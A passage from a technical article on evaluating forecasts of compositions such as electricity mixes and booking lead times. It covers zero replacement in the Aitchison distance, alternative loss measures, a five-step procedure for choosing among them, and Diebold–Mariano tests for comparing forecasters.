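| 1% | 0 | 0.62 | C |
| 0.65% | 0.38 | 0.36 | D |
| 0.325% | 0.98 | 0.55 | D |
| 0.1% | 2.00 | 1.50 | D |
| 0.01% | 4.00 | 3.48 | D |

The country and the forecasts are the same in every row. C wins with a replacement of 1%, because the adjusted outcome is then identical to C. The ranking changes at about 0.66%, and D wins at every smaller value.

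The table's second and third values come from the 65% rule. If the agency reports no share below 1%, the rule gives 0.65% and the forecasts score almost the same. If it rounds to whole percentages, a zero means less than 0.5%, so the rule gives 0.325% and D scores clearly better.

D's advantage comes entirely from solar. The squared distance splits into an error among gas, nuclear and wind, and an error in solar relative to those three. D's errors among the three contribute 0.10 whatever the replacement value. Its solar error contributes 0.29 when the replacement value is 1%, and 2.15, or 95% of the total, when it is 0.1%. As the replacement value gets smaller, the comparison depends increasingly on which forecast put less in solar, and a 20-point error elsewhere hardly affects the result.

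Song and Hong found the same effect in their diary data. They used a statistical model to sort respondents into two groups by how they divided their day, and repeated the analysis with nine replacement values, from 5 minutes a day (the smallest daily average the diary can record) down to 0.1. Even at 5 minutes, the groups largely matched who had and hadn't recorded any gaming, with an agreement score of 0.83 out of 1. At 0.25 minutes and below, the match was perfect. When they allowed five groups, the groups also no longer separated heavy from light players at the smallest values. Song and Hong therefore advise researchers to check whether a result depends on who has a zero before interpreting it.

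One popular method for replacing zeros in counts makes this worse, because it sets each replacement roughly in proportion to the part's overall share. In the diaries, it replaced zeros for gaming, the rarest activity, with only 0.43 minutes a day, and zeros for communication with 3.35 minutes. Small categories therefore had the most extreme logarithms.

The replacement value also changes which forecast a forecaster should issue. Suppose solar's share is equally likely to be 0% or 2%, and the ratios among the other sources are certain. The expected share is 1%. If the evaluator replaces zeros with 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%, the best forecast under the squared Aitchison distance is about 1.4%, 0.45% or 0.14% respectively. Without a replacement value there is no best forecast, because every positive forecast has an infinite expected loss. Forecasters therefore need to know the replacement value before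 they submit.

### Trouble starts before zero

Tiny positive shares remain a problem even after zeros are replaced. Templ (2026), in *Log-Ratio Propagation on the Simplex*, studies errors that multiply one part of a composition by some factor, perhaps because an instrument drifted. Such an error moves the composition by the distance that the earlier rule gives for a forecast with one wrong part. Templ's example is a rock containing four oxides in the proportions (40, 30, 20, 10)%. If the second reading is three times its true value, the recorded composition becomes (25, 56.25, 12.5, 6.25)%. The clr value of the second oxide rises by 0.824 and each of the others falls by 0.275, which gives an Aitchison distance of 0.95.

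A threefold error in a 0.1% share would move the composition just as far as the same error in a larger share. In Templ's model, every part also has the same chance of an error, and the errors don't depend on the share. Templ deliberately leaves out values below a detection limit, where the error does depend on the true share.

Relative errors in published shares are usually largest in the smallest parts. This table shows how far rounding to one decimal place can move a four-part outcome if the true value of one share is at the bottom of its rounding interval and the other shares keep their ratios.

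| Published share | Lowest possible true share | Aitchison distance between the two |
|---|---|---|
| 50.0% | 49.95% | 0.002 |
| 2.0% | 1.95% | 0.02 |
| 0.5% | 0.45% | 0.09 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.60 |
| 0.0% | 0% | no limit |

The error at 0.1% is four times forecast B's distance in the running example. By the triangle inequality, it can raise or lower a forecaster's distance by up to 0.60. It can also reverse a ranking. For example, if the published share is 0.1%, a forecast of 0.14% beats one of 0.06%, other things being equal. But if the true share was 0.07%, the forecast of 0.06% was better.

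Sampling error has a similar effect. In a random poll of 1,000 people, the standard error is 1.5 points for a party at 40% and 0.3 points for a party at 1%. In a four-party composition, those errors correspond to Aitchison distances of about 0.06 and 0.28. Forecast scores measured against a poll would therefore contain more noise from the 1% party than from the 40% party.

A row with more parts is also more likely to contain an error. Templ calculates that if 2% of the entries in a table with 50 parts are wrong, about 64% of the rows contain at least one wrong entry. If 5% are wrong, over 92% of the rows do. Most rows in a detailed table of market shares could therefore contain an error even if nearly all of its figures were accurate.

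### A test of eleven replacement methods

*A critical comparison of handling zeros in high-dimensional compositional count data* (2026) compared eleven methods for replacing zeros on data where the true values were known. The data were counts of 3,937 microbial genes in 89 rabbit samples, with no zeros. The researchers drew 50, 500 or 1,000 genes at random. In every second gene they set the lowest counts to zero, ranging from the lowest 5% to the lowest 80%, and then replaced those zeros using each method. They ran each setting 500 times.

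They judged the methods by the average Aitchison distance between the true and the filled-in samples, divided by the largest distance between any two samples. They also judged them by the change in the covariances, which describe how the genes vary together, and tested whether rounding the filled-in values up to whole counts helped.

Several methods often failed to produce an answer. One robust regression method never gave a valid result. A method that simulates missing values worked only with 50 genes, and even then it failed in 28% of runs when zeros were fewest and 91% when they were most common. Two methods performed consistently well. One, lrSVD, estimates the missing values from a few common patterns across all the samples. The other replaces each zero with a random number between 10% and 100% of the threshold below which the counts became zeros.

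Multiplicative replacement with 65% of the threshold did reasonably well on the Aitchison distance when there were few zeros. It did worse on covariances, because giving every zero in a column the same value creates artificial similarity. It was also unstable when there were many zeros or the counts covered a very wide range, occasionally producing samples with only negative values. Setting every zero to 1 was among the less accurate methods. The researchers recommend lrSVD as a dependable default, but no method was best on every criterion.

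A regression method called PLS scored badly even though most of its estimates were close to the true counts. In a run the researchers examined closely, the method had produced extremely small values for a single gene, and the logarithms of those values inflated the error. Rounding the values up to 1 greatly improved the score, which the researchers attribute to a less sensitive measure rather than better estimates. A forecaster who is accurate on every large share but gives a small one 0.0001% can be penalised in the same way. An evaluator who sets a floor of 0.1% would remove most of that penalty without making the forecast any better.

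The ranking of methods transfers less well to forecast evaluation. lrSVD needs many samples and many parts to find common patterns, but a forecast evaluation may have only one outcome with four shares. Even with a long series of outcomes, using lrSVD would mean scoring forecasters against a model's estimate. Random draws are unsuitable because luck can decide the winner. If the solar zero in the C and D example meant "below 1%", replacing it with a random draw between 0.1% and 1% would make D win about 62% of the time and C the rest. Averaging over many draws would remove the luck, but the result would still depend on the chosen range.

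The study also covers only zeros that replaced positive counts, because the researchers created them by deleting small values. Its results give no support for replacing zeros that represent true absences.

### What an evaluator can do

The simplest option is to fix the replacement value in advance and use it for everyone. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021) describes a contest that did this for a related problem. Participants estimated what share of a set of documents belonged to each class, and one of the two error measures divided by the true share, which could be zero. The organisers therefore added a constant ε to every true and predicted share and rescaled them to sum to 1:

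new share = (share + ε) / (1 + Dε), with ε = 1/(2 × number of documents in the sample)

For a sample of 1,000 documents, ε is 0.05%. *Evaluation Measures for Quantification* (2018) uses the same constant. ε depends only on the sample size, so the organisers can't adjust it after seeing the results to favour anyone.

Adding the constant to every share also prevents a forecast of zero from scoring better than a tiny positive one. Suppose the outcome is (50, 30, 18, 2)% and the evaluator replaces only the zeros, with 0.1%. A forecaster who gets the other ratios right and gives solar 0% has a distance of 2.6. One who gives solar 0.001% has a distance of 6.6, although that forecast is slightly closer to the truth. An evaluator who prefers multiplicative replacement can avoid this by also raising every share below the replacement value to that value, in both forecasts and outcomes.

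Moreo, González and del Coz (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis*, use a similar adjustment because log-ratios become unstable near zero. They move every composition part of the way towards equal shares:

new share = (1 − λ) × share + λ/D

This is the contest's formula in another form, with λ = Dε/(1 + Dε). Moreo and colleagues prove that as λ approaches 1, the clr values become proportional to each share's difference from equal shares. The Aitchison distance then ranks forecasts as squared errors in percentage points would. Increasing the constant therefore gradually replaces a comparison of ratios with a comparison of percentage points. In the C and D example, D wins at λ = 4% (0.51 against 0.59), but C wins at λ = 10% (0.27 against 0.36).

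A fixed value makes the comparison fair but isn't necessarily the right value, so the ranking is worth reporting over a range of values as well. *Robust Log-Contrast Regression for High-Dimensional Compositional Microbiome Data with Outliers* (2026) shows that such a check can be reported briefly. The study's method selects the microbes that help predict an outcome, and its main analysis added 0.5 to the counts and selected 16. Adding 0.1 selected 18, including 14 of the original 16, and adding 1 selected 13, including 12 of the original 16. The estimated effect had the same direction for every microbe that the analyses had in common. The main conclusions therefore hold across these values, although the selection of some marginal microbes depends on the value added.

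The range of replacement values should cover the shares that the recorded zero could represent. For C and D, the evaluator can report that the ranking changes at 0.66%. If the agency rounds to one decimal place, solar's true share was below 0.05%, so D scores better at every plausible value. The Aitchison ranking is then robust to the choice of replacement value, but that doesn't show that log-ratios suit the user. A user who cares about terawatt-hours would still be better served by C, because D misplaced ten times as much electricity.

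Merging rare parts avoids inventing a number. With wind and solar combined, the outcome is (50, 32, 18)%, and C does better, by 0.04 to 0.31. But a merger can hide the error the user cares about, as it did for forecast A. Song and Hong recommend merging only parts that aren't the focus of the study, and this rule is sensible for forecasts too. One way to choose the merger in advance is to combine every source that produced less than 1% in the previous year.

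If a rare part is important and its zeros are true absences, a measure that allows zeros is the better choice. Firth and Sammut suggest a distance that resembles Aitchison's when compositions are close but uses ratios without logarithms. Tsagris and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can handle zero shares. Both measures lose some of the Aitchison distance's attractive properties, but neither requires the evaluator to guess a value to replace zeros.

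## Other measures and how to choose among them

An evaluator who doesn't want to replace a zero share with an invented number can use a measure that accepts zeros. But measures also differ in which forecast is best for the same beliefs and in how they count errors in small shares, so switching can change which forecaster ranks first.

Navas gives an example with three parts and a target of (45, 45, 10)%. Forecast H, (40, 40, 20)%, is too high on the small part, and forecast L, (49, 49, 2)%, is too low on it. In Navas's version, the target is the expected shares, and each forecaster gives the same forecast on every date. For squared error and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, each forecaster's average loss above the unavoidable minimum then equals the loss measured against the target. This equality does not hold here for the other measures, so their figures are for a single date on which the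 outcome was exactly (45, 45, 10)%.

| Measure | R code, with shares as fractions | H | L | Closer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | `sum(abs(f-y))/2` | 0.10 | 0.08 | L |
| Sum of squared errors | `sum((f-y)^2)` | 0.0150 | 0.0096 | L |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | `sum(ifelse(y>0, y*log(y/f), 0))` | 0.0367 | 0.0843 | H |
| Fisher–Rao distance | `2*acos(min(1, sum(sqrt(f*y))))` | 0.28 | 0.36 | H |
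| Aitchison distance | `r <- log(f/y); sqrt(sum((r-mean(r))^2))` | 0.66 | 1.38 | H |

The rows are on different scales, so values can only be compared within a row. L is closer in percentage points, but H is closer on the other three measures because it makes the small part 2.25 times too large relative to the others, while L makes it 5.4 times too small.

### Errors in percentage points

The mean absolute error is the total absolute error divided by the number of parts, and total variation is half the total absolute error:

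mean absolute error = (|f₁ − y₁| + … + |f_D − y_D|) / D

total variation = (|f₁ − y₁| + … + |f_D − y_D|) / 2

H misses by 5, 5 and 10 points, which gives a total variation of 10 points and a mean absolute error of 6.7. L misses by 4, 4 and 8 points, which gives a total variation of 8 points and a mean absolute error of 5.3. The two measures always rank forecasts of the same parts identically. However, the mean absolute error tends to shrink as the number of parts grows, while total variation ranges from 0 to 1 for any number of parts.

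Total variation is also the largest error in the combined share of any group of parts, and the group made up of all the parts that the forecaster overstated has that error. Forecast A of the electricity mix has a total variation of 4 points, so it can't be more than 4 points wrong about wind and solar together, or about any other combination.

Total variation can bound the error of a hotel's pickup forecast, which estimates a month's final bookings by dividing the bookings so far by the fraction that has usually arrived by that date. Suppose the usual fraction is 40%, and the total variation between this year's lead times (the gaps between booking and stay) and the usual ones is 8 percentage points. The true fraction is then between 32% and 48%, so the forecast can be wrong by at most 8/40, or 20%, of the actual final bookings. *Impact by design* (Katz, 2025) describes a bound that depends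 on the same two quantities.

Zeros cause no difficulty. For lead times, *Coupled Supply and Demand Forecasting in Platform Accommodation Markets* presents this as an advantage gained by giving up the Aitchison distance's geometric properties.

For a single quantity, the median has the lowest expected absolute error, but the medians of several shares needn't add up to 100%. At the best forecast under total variation, every part has the same chance of ending up above its forecast. If one part had a higher chance than another, moving a little share to it from the other would lower the expected error. For the earlier Dirichlet beliefs with expected shares of (45, 45, 10)%, the medians add up to about 97%. The best forecast is about (46, 46, 8)%, and each part has a 47% chance of ending up above its forecast.

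The sum of squared errors is

(f₁ − y₁)² + … + (f_D − y_D)²

For H this is 0.05² + 0.05² + 0.10² = 0.0150, and for L it is 0.04² + 0.04² + 0.08² = 0.0096. The best forecast is the expected shares, and zeros again cause no problems. L gets no extra penalty for putting the small part close to zero.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of an outcome from a forecast is

y₁ ln(y₁/f₁) + … + y_D ln(y_D/f_D)

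For H, each large part contributes 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.40) = 0.0530 and the small part contributes 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.20) = −0.0693, for a total of 0.0367. For L, each large part contributes −0.0383 and the small part contributes 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.02) = 0.1609, for a total of 0.0843. The total is never negative, although single terms can be.

The expected shares are the best forecast under both the divergence and squared error, but the two losses rank H and L in opposite orders. Navas explains that, for small errors, the divergence divides each squared error by the part's forecast share. L's small part has a forecast share of 2%, so its error counts heavily.

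The divergence suits shares that serve as probabilities for individual cases. Suppose 1,000 people choose among three brands in the proportions (45, 45, 10)%. The log probability that a forecast gives to their choices is lower than a perfect forecast's by 1,000 times the divergence. This shortfall is 36.7 for H and 84.3 for L, and it might matter to a lender who uses forecast shares to price loans for individual borrowers.

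A part with a zero outcome adds nothing to the divergence, because 0 × ln 0 counts as 0. In the earlier example with no solar power, forecast C put 1% in solar and had the other ratios right, while forecast D put 0.5% in solar but misjudged gas by 9.5 points. Their divergences are 0.010 and 0.025, so C scores better, with no need to replace the zero. However, the divergence is infinite if a forecast gives zero to a part that turns out to be positive.

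The divergence is also less sensitive to small parts than the Aitchison distance. Forecast A of the electricity mix, which doubled the solar share, has a divergence of 0.0085, 2.5 times B's 0.0034, while its squared Aitchison distance is about 18 times B's.

To allow zeros on both sides, Tsagris and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the forecast and the outcome with the midpoint between them, mᵢ = (fᵢ + yᵢ)/2:

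sum over the parts of yᵢ ln(yᵢ/mᵢ) + fᵢ ln(fᵢ/mᵢ)

It never exceeds 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. H scores 0.020 and L scores 0.031. The best forecast under this measure has no simple formula, so forecasters generally have to find it numerically.

### Hellinger and Fisher–Rao distance

The Hellinger and Fisher–Rao distances both use the sphere formed by the square roots of the shares. The Hellinger distance is the straight line through the sphere between two compositions, and the Fisher–Rao distance is proportional to the length of the arc along its surface:

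squared Hellinger distance = (√f₁ − √y₁)² + … + (√f_D − √y_D)²

Fisher–Rao distance = 2 arccos(√(f₁y₁) + … + √(f_Dy_D))

The sum inside the arccosine is 0.9899 for H and 0.9839 for L. These give Fisher–Rao distances of 0.28 and 0.36, and squared Hellinger distances of 0.020 and 0.032. Some authors halve the squared Hellinger distance.

Both distances depend on the forecast and the outcome only through that sum, so on any single date they rank forecasts identically. Over many dates they can rank them differently, because their best forecasts differ. Under the squared Hellinger distance, the best forecast is found by averaging the square roots of each share's possible values, squaring the averages and rescaling them to add up to 1. Under the squared Fisher–Rao distance, it is the Fréchet mean, which software finds by iteration. Navas shows that the Hellinger version gives less influence to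 outcomes far from the forecast.

The Fisher–Rao distance never exceeds π, so it stays finite when a share is zero. If solar produced nothing and the forecast gets the ratios among the other sources right, the distance is 0.20 for a forecast of 1% solar and 1.37 for a forecast of 40%. The distances for C and D are 0.20 and 0.24, so C is again closer.

### Power transformations

The measures so far differ mainly in how much weight they give to small parts, and a power transformation turns that weight into a setting. Clarotto, Allard and Menafoglio (2021), in *A new class of α-transformations for the spatial analysis of Compositional Data*, raise each share to a power α, divide by α and subtract the average across the parts:

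zᵢ = (xᵢ^α − average of x₁^α, …, x_D^α) / α

The distance between two compositions is the straight-line distance between their z values. At α = 1 it is the square root of the sum of squared errors, and as α approaches 0 it becomes the Aitchison distance.

Changing a share x by a small amount e changes x^α/α by about x^(α−1) × e, so the squared error is multiplied by x^(2α−2) before the average is subtracted. This weight is 1 at α = 1 and 1/x at α = ½, and it approaches 1/x² as α approaches 0. If a forecast has equally small errors, in percentage points, on a 2% part and a 50% part, the error in the 2% part counts the same as the other under squared error, 25 times as much at α = ½, and 625 times as much under the squared Aitchison distance. For small errors, the Kullback–Leibler, Hellinger and Fisher–Rao measures all behave like α = ½.

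The change of winner between H and L is therefore gradual.

| α | Distance of H | Distance of L |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.122 | 0.098 |
| 0.75 | 0.183 | 0.175 |
| 0.5 | 0.277 | 0.333 |
| 0.25 | 0.425 | 0.666 |
| approaching 0 | 0.662 | 1.384 |

The two forecasts tie at an α of about 0.70. Any α above 0 allows zeros, but the choice of α can then change the ranking, just as the choice of replacement value can. C scores better than D at α = 0.5 (0.18 against 0.24), but D scores better than C at α = 0.2 (1.57 against 1.73), and the ranking changes at about 0.38.

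The best forecast under the squared distance is the average of the transformed outcomes, converted back to shares numerically. An earlier version of the transformation, in *A data-based power transformation for compositional data* (Tsagris, Preston and Wood, 2011), has an explicit formula for the best forecast. It raises each share to the power α and rescales the results to add up to 1 before comparing them. The forecaster averages these rescaled powers for each part, raises the averages to the power 1/α and rescales again. The resulting forecast equals the expected shares at α = 1 and approaches the centre as α approaches 0.

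Tsagris, Preston and Wood argue that α should be chosen partly from the data. Like Sharp, they found that the closed geometric mean can fall outside the data. In their artificial set of 30 compositions, one part's share is always between 42% and 44%, but its share in the closed geometric mean is 47.8%. For the Arctic lake sediments in Aitchison's book, they chose the α that made the transformed compositions look most like draws from a normal distribution, which was 0.362.

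Clarotto and colleagues choose α by a similar method and test it on land cover, predicting the mix at one place from the mixes at others. When every share was positive, neither raw shares nor log-ratios gave the best predictions on any measure they considered, and the intermediate α described the data better. When many compositions contained zeros, values of α close to 0 predicted poorly.

These results are useful for building a forecasting model but are weaker grounds for choosing a loss, because the value of α that makes the data look normal may have nothing to do with how much different errors matter to the user. An evaluator who fits α to the outcomes also chooses the loss after seeing them. If there is no measure of how much errors matter, α = ½ is a reasonable setting for a user who cares about small parts, but less than the Aitchison distance implies.

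### When the parts have an order

None of the measures above uses the order of the parts. The income-band example showed this drawback for the Aitchison distance and the total absolute error. Cappelletti-Montano, Musio and Piras (2026), in *Regression models for ordinal compositional data*, make the same objection about survey answers, because the Aitchison geometry doesn't account for "satisfied" being closer to "very satisfied" than to "dissatisfied".

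*Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* forecasts a ten-part composition of lead times, from 0 months to 9 months or more, and scores it by the Aitchison distance and the mean absolute error. Suppose 91% of the outcome falls in month 0 and 1% in each of the other nine parts. One forecaster puts the 91% in month 1, another puts it in the part for 9 months or more, and both put 1% in every other part. Both forecasts have an Aitchison distance of 6.38 and a total variation of 0.90 from the outcome. A company planning its cash flow could cope with an error of one month, but an error of nine months or more could be disastrous.

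The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, measures how much share would have to move and how far. For parts in order, it compares cumulative shares:

W = |F₁(f) − F₁(y)| + … + |F_{D−1}(f) − F_{D−1}(y)|

where Fᵢ is the sum of the first i shares. The forecast that is one month out has a distance of 0.9, because 90% of the bookings have to move by one month. The forecast that is nine months out has a distance of 8.1. *Distributional Fitting and Tail Analysis of Lead-Time Compositions* (2026) applies this formula to lead times of 0 to 365 days to compare when guests book nights with when the revenue is booked, and notes that the distance remains well defined when some days have no share.

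The basic formula counts every step between neighbouring parts as 1. Cappelletti-Montano and colleagues multiply each term by a weight aᵢ, the distance from part i to the next. The weights matter when the parts have unequal widths. *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* also forecasts lengths of stay in seven parts: 1, 2 and 3 nights, then 4–7, 8–14, 15–27, and 28 or more. Measured between the midpoints of the ranges, the first five steps are 1, 1, 2.5, 5.5 and 10 nights. The last part has no upper limit, so the evaluator has to choose the length of the sixth step. Months of the year need a different formula because December is next to January.

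Each term of the Wasserstein distance is the absolute error in one cumulative share, so the median of that cumulative share minimises the term's expected value. These medians never decrease from one part to the next, so subtracting neighbouring medians gives a valid composition, which is the best forecast under this distance.

These medians can be far from the true shares when the outcome comes from a small sample. Suppose 40% of guests book in month 0, 35% in month 1 and 25% in month 2, and the outcome is a single guest's booking. A forecaster who issues the true shares has an expected Wasserstein distance of 0.855, while one who puts 100% in month 1 has 0.65. If the evaluator squares each gap between the forecast and observed cumulative shares before adding, the true shares have the lower expected score, 0.43 against 0.65.

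The squared Cramér distance is the sum of the squared cumulative gaps, and the forecast that minimises its expected value is the expected shares. *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (2024) recommends the Cramér distance for evaluating forecasts because it rewards truthful predictions, which the Wasserstein distances don't. But it is sensitive mainly to differences in location and only weakly to differences in spread. When the outcome is a single case, the sum of squared gaps is a version of the continuous ranked probability score, which Waghmare and Ziegel describe as meteorology's most popular score for real-valued quantities. When each outcome is based on thousands of bookings, sampling noise causes little difference between the Cramér and Wasserstein distances.

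Squaring can also happen after the distance has been calculated. *Wasserstein Exponential Smoothing for Distributional Time Series Forecasting* (2026) fits its model by minimising the average squared Wasserstein distance and bases its significance tests on squared distances, but its tables report the average Wasserstein error. Readers should check that the tables and tests in such a comparison use the same loss.

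Measures based on cumulative shares are not very sensitive to changes in small parts. Stays of 28 nights or more made up about 1.5% of bookings before the pandemic. Doubling that share by taking from the neighbouring part adds only 0.015 to the Wasserstein distance when adjacent parts are 1 apart.

### Choosing a measure

An evaluator can settle the choice by working through five steps before seeing any forecasts.

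1. Write down what the user will do with the forecast. If the errors have a known cost, use that cost as the loss. A planner who multiplies shares by a total needs squared error or total variation. A user who treats shares as probabilities for individual cases needs the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and one who studies growth or relative appeal needs the Aitchison distance. If a decision depends on a threshold, score that directly. Suppose a party needs 5% of the vote to enter parliament and gets 10%. H correctly puts it in parliament and L wrongly leaves it out, but L still has the lower squared error.

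2. Decide how much small parts matter. Ask the user whether doubling the odds of a 2% part is as serious a mistake as doubling the odds of a 40% part. If it is, the Aitchison distance fits. If only the number of misplaced points matters, stay with percentage points. For users in between, Fisher–Rao or a power of ½ is a compromise. A user who cares about only one part, such as solar, may be better served by scoring that part alone.

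3. Check for zeros in past outcomes, and ask whether they could occur in the forecasts. If a zero is a true absence, avoid the Aitchison distance. If it comes from rounding, either use a measure that accepts zeros or fix a replacement value and test the ranking over a range of values. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, require positive forecasts.

4. Check whether the parts have an order. If they do, and the distance between parts affects the user, use cumulative shares. The squared Cramér distance is the safer choice when the outcome comes from a small sample.

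5. Tell forecasters which summary to submit, using the table below. With forecasts that already exist, work backwards: find out which summary the forecasters issued and use a loss for which that summary is the best forecast. If nobody knows, a narrow win may only show whose summary happened to suit the loss.

| Measure | Summary to request | Zeros | Ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, mean absolute error | Shares that each part has the same chance of exceeding | Accepts them | Relative size of errors, order |
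| Sum of squared errors | Expected shares | Accepts them | Relative size of errors, order |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Expected shares | Accepts them in outcomes; infinite if a forecast of zero is wrong | Order |
| Squared Hellinger distance | Squares of the average square roots, closed | Accepts them | Order |
| Squared Fisher–Rao distance | Fréchet mean on the sphere | Accepts them | Order |
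| Squared power distance, α between 0 and 1 | Average of the transformed outcomes, converted back | Accepts them | Order |
| Squared Aitchison distance | Centre | Needs a replacement value | Size of the part, order |
| Wasserstein distance | Median of each cumulative share, converted to shares | Accepts them | Relative size of errors |
| Squared Cramér distance | Expected shares | Accepts them | Relative size of errors |

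The steps can point to different measures. A hotel company may want to forecast cash flow, for which the order of the lead times matters, and also to track the growth of very early bookings, which are a tiny share of the total. No measure in the table suits both purposes well. The company should run two comparisons, request a suitable forecast for each, and decide in advance which comparison will determine the winner if the results differ.

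## Comparing forecasters over many dates

A forecaster's average score over many dates is a better guide to skill than any single score. Comparing averages is fair only if the forecasters predicted the same dates, and a small gap between two averages can still be due to luck.

### Scoring and averaging

Before collecting forecasts, the evaluator chooses the parts, the loss and the rule for zeros, and tells the forecasters which summary to submit. These choices stay the same throughout. If a statistics agency starts publishing rooftop solar separately halfway through the period, the evaluator should add it back to the other solar power, because Aitchison distances on four parts and on five aren't comparable.

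The usual design has a rolling origin. The origin is the date on which a forecaster issues a forecast, and the horizon is the time between the origin and the date being forecast. At each origin, the forecaster uses only the data available by then to predict, for example, each of the next twelve months. The origin then moves forward by a month, and the forecaster updates the model and predicts again.

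Suppose the table `f` contains the forecasts, one per row, the table `y` contains the matching outcomes, and the vector `h` contains the horizons. In R, `r <- log(f/y); loss <- rowSums((r - rowMeans(r))^2)` calculates each forecast's loss as a squared Aitchison distance, and `tapply(loss, h, mean)` averages the losses by horizon.

Averaging distances without squaring them can change which forecaster ranks first, as well as the target. Suppose a steady forecaster has a distance of 0.10 on each of ten dates, while an erratic one has 0.05 on nine dates and 0.50 on the tenth. The erratic forecaster has the lower average distance, 0.095 against 0.10, but the steady forecaster has the lower average squared distance, 0.010 against 0.027.

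Each average should cover the same target dates for every forecaster, and preferably for every horizon. If the data end in January, they include the outcome of a one-month forecast issued in November but not of a six-month one. The six-month average then leaves out some issue dates, and a difference between horizons may only reflect which months they cover.

Some studies report a second measure alongside the Aitchison distance. *Independent Component Discovery in Temporal Count Data* (2026) reports the mean absolute error of the counts and the mean Aitchison distance for forecasts of counts over time, such as counts of microbes. These can disagree even when no part is small, because the Aitchison distance ignores the total count. A forecaster who predicts twice the right number of every microbe has a large error in counts and an Aitchison distance of zero. To apply both measures to the shares,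 an evaluator has to convert the predicted and observed counts to shares before computing the absolute error.

### Naive forecasts and combinations

An average loss means little without a benchmark. The standard benchmark is a forecast that needs no model, such as the latest known mix or the mix in the same month a year earlier. A seasonal series needs both, because the latest mix is often more accurate one month ahead but less accurate than the year-earlier mix six months ahead.

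Katz (2026), in *Forecasting the Evolving Composition of Guest Origin Markets in Platform Bookings*, forecast where Airbnb guests come from in each of four destination regions. Each composition had eight parts: seven countries and "other". The main model assumed a Dirichlet distribution whose mean depends on recent months and the season. For Europe, the Middle East and Africa, its mean absolute error was 0.60 percentage points, 27% less than the 0.82 points from repeating the latest mix. For Asia-Pacific, repeating the latest mix did better, with 1.44 points against 1.63. Katz thinks this is because the share of Chinese guests was recovering so persistently after the pandemic that extrapolation captured most of the change. Averaged over the four regions, exponential smoothing of the log-ratios had the lowest error, at 0.86 points against 0.89 for the Dirichlet model.

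A combination of the competing forecasts is a harder benchmark to beat. Ma (2026), in *Information aggregation based trend prediction of energy structure*, combines several models' forecasts of China's primary energy production, using annual data from 2000 to 2021. A search algorithm picks the weights for each year that bring the combination closest to the actual mix. This requires knowing the outcome, so for future years Ma forecasts the weights too. An evaluator should score a combination only if its weights were fixed before the outcome was known.

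The best way to combine forecasts depends on the loss. Ma averages the shares themselves. The equal-weight average of forecasts A and B of the electricity mix is (50, 30, 17, 3)%, which has a total absolute error of 2 points, compared with 8 for each forecast alone. Its Aitchison distance is 0.37, better than A's 0.61 but much worse than B's 0.15, because solar is still 50% too high.

Averaging the clr values suits the squared Aitchison distance better. The combination's squared distance from the outcome equals its members' average squared distance from the outcome minus their average squared distance from the combination. The combination therefore can't score worse than its members do on average. For A and B, the combination scores 0.104 and the members average 0.200, but B alone scores 0.022. Combining helps most when the members have different errors of similar size.

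### Testing whether a gap is luck

Forecasters who cover the same dates face the same difficult ones, so the evaluator should compare their losses date by date. Suppose one forecaster's losses on four dates are 0.30, 0.90, 0.40 and 1.00, and a rival's are 0.25, 0.84, 0.36 and 0.93. The averages are 0.65 and 0.595, a small gap next to the variation from date to date. But the rival's loss is lower on all four dates, by 0.05, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.07, which is much stronger evidence for the rival than the averages alone.

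The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed a test of such differences in 1995. Let dₜ be one forecaster's loss minus the other's on date t, and d̄ the average of these differences over n dates. The test statistic is

DM = d̄ / √(V/n)

V = γ₀ + 2 × (γ₁ + … + γ_{h−1})

where γ₀ is the variance of the differences, γₖ is the covariance between differences k dates apart, and h is the horizon. If the two forecasters are equally good in the long run and there are many dates, values beyond about ±2 are unlikely.

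The covariances are needed because forecasts overlap. Twelve-month forecasts issued in January and February have eleven months in common, so the same surprise can affect both. If an unexpected drought in June cuts hydropower for the rest of the year, a forecaster who happened to predict low hydropower will beat the rival in a whole run of monthly forecasts because of that one event. Treating those results as independent would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

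This R code computes the statistic from the differences `d` at a single horizon `h`: `g <- acf(d, h-1, "covariance", plot=FALSE)$acf; mean(d)/sqrt((g[1]+2*sum(g[-1]))/length(d))`. The estimate of V can be negative in short series. The Newey–West method avoids this by giving less weight to covariances between more distant dates.

With few dates, the test finds significant differences too often. A common correction multiplies the statistic by

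√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]

and compares the result with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The factor is 0.81 for 61 forecasts looking twelve months ahead, and 0.49 for five forecasts looking three months ahead.

Katz's guest-origin study shows how much the treatment of overlap can matter. Its 14 forecast origins, three months apart, and six horizons give 84 differences. For Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the test statistic for the Dirichlet model was −5.93 against the latest mix, −7.34 against exponential smoothing, −2.26 against last year's mix (p = 0.013) and −1.59 against SARIMA, a standard seasonal model (p = 0.058). But the test pools all six horizons, and its Newey–West variance estimate allows only for correlation between neighbouring rows.

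Suppose that the six differences from one origin have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, that the origins are independent, and that the rows list the horizons in order. The variance of the average is 3.5 times what 84 independent differences would give, but the variance estimate would be only about 1.4 times the independent value. Correcting for this would shrink the statistics to about −3.8, −4.7, −1.4 and −1.0. A one-sided 5% test with 14 independent origins requires a statistic below −1.77, so the wins over the latest mix and exponential smoothing would remain significant, but the win over last year's mix would not. An evaluator can avoid assuming a correlation by averaging the six differences from each origin and testing the 14 averages, though forecasts from neighbouring origins would still overlap by three months.

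A test may also find no clear difference between two models. Katz compared two versions of a Dirichlet model for the shares of cash, securities, loans and other assets held by American banks, using 104 weekly one-week-ahead forecasts. Paired tests found no significant difference in squared error, absolute error, the probability given to the outcome, or the coverage of the forecast intervals, whichever of the four parts was the reference for the log-ratios. Katz recommends one version because the software that fits the other sometimes breaks down. This is a sensible way to choose when the scores can't separate two models, although the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that they are equally accurate.

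### Finding the source of the loss

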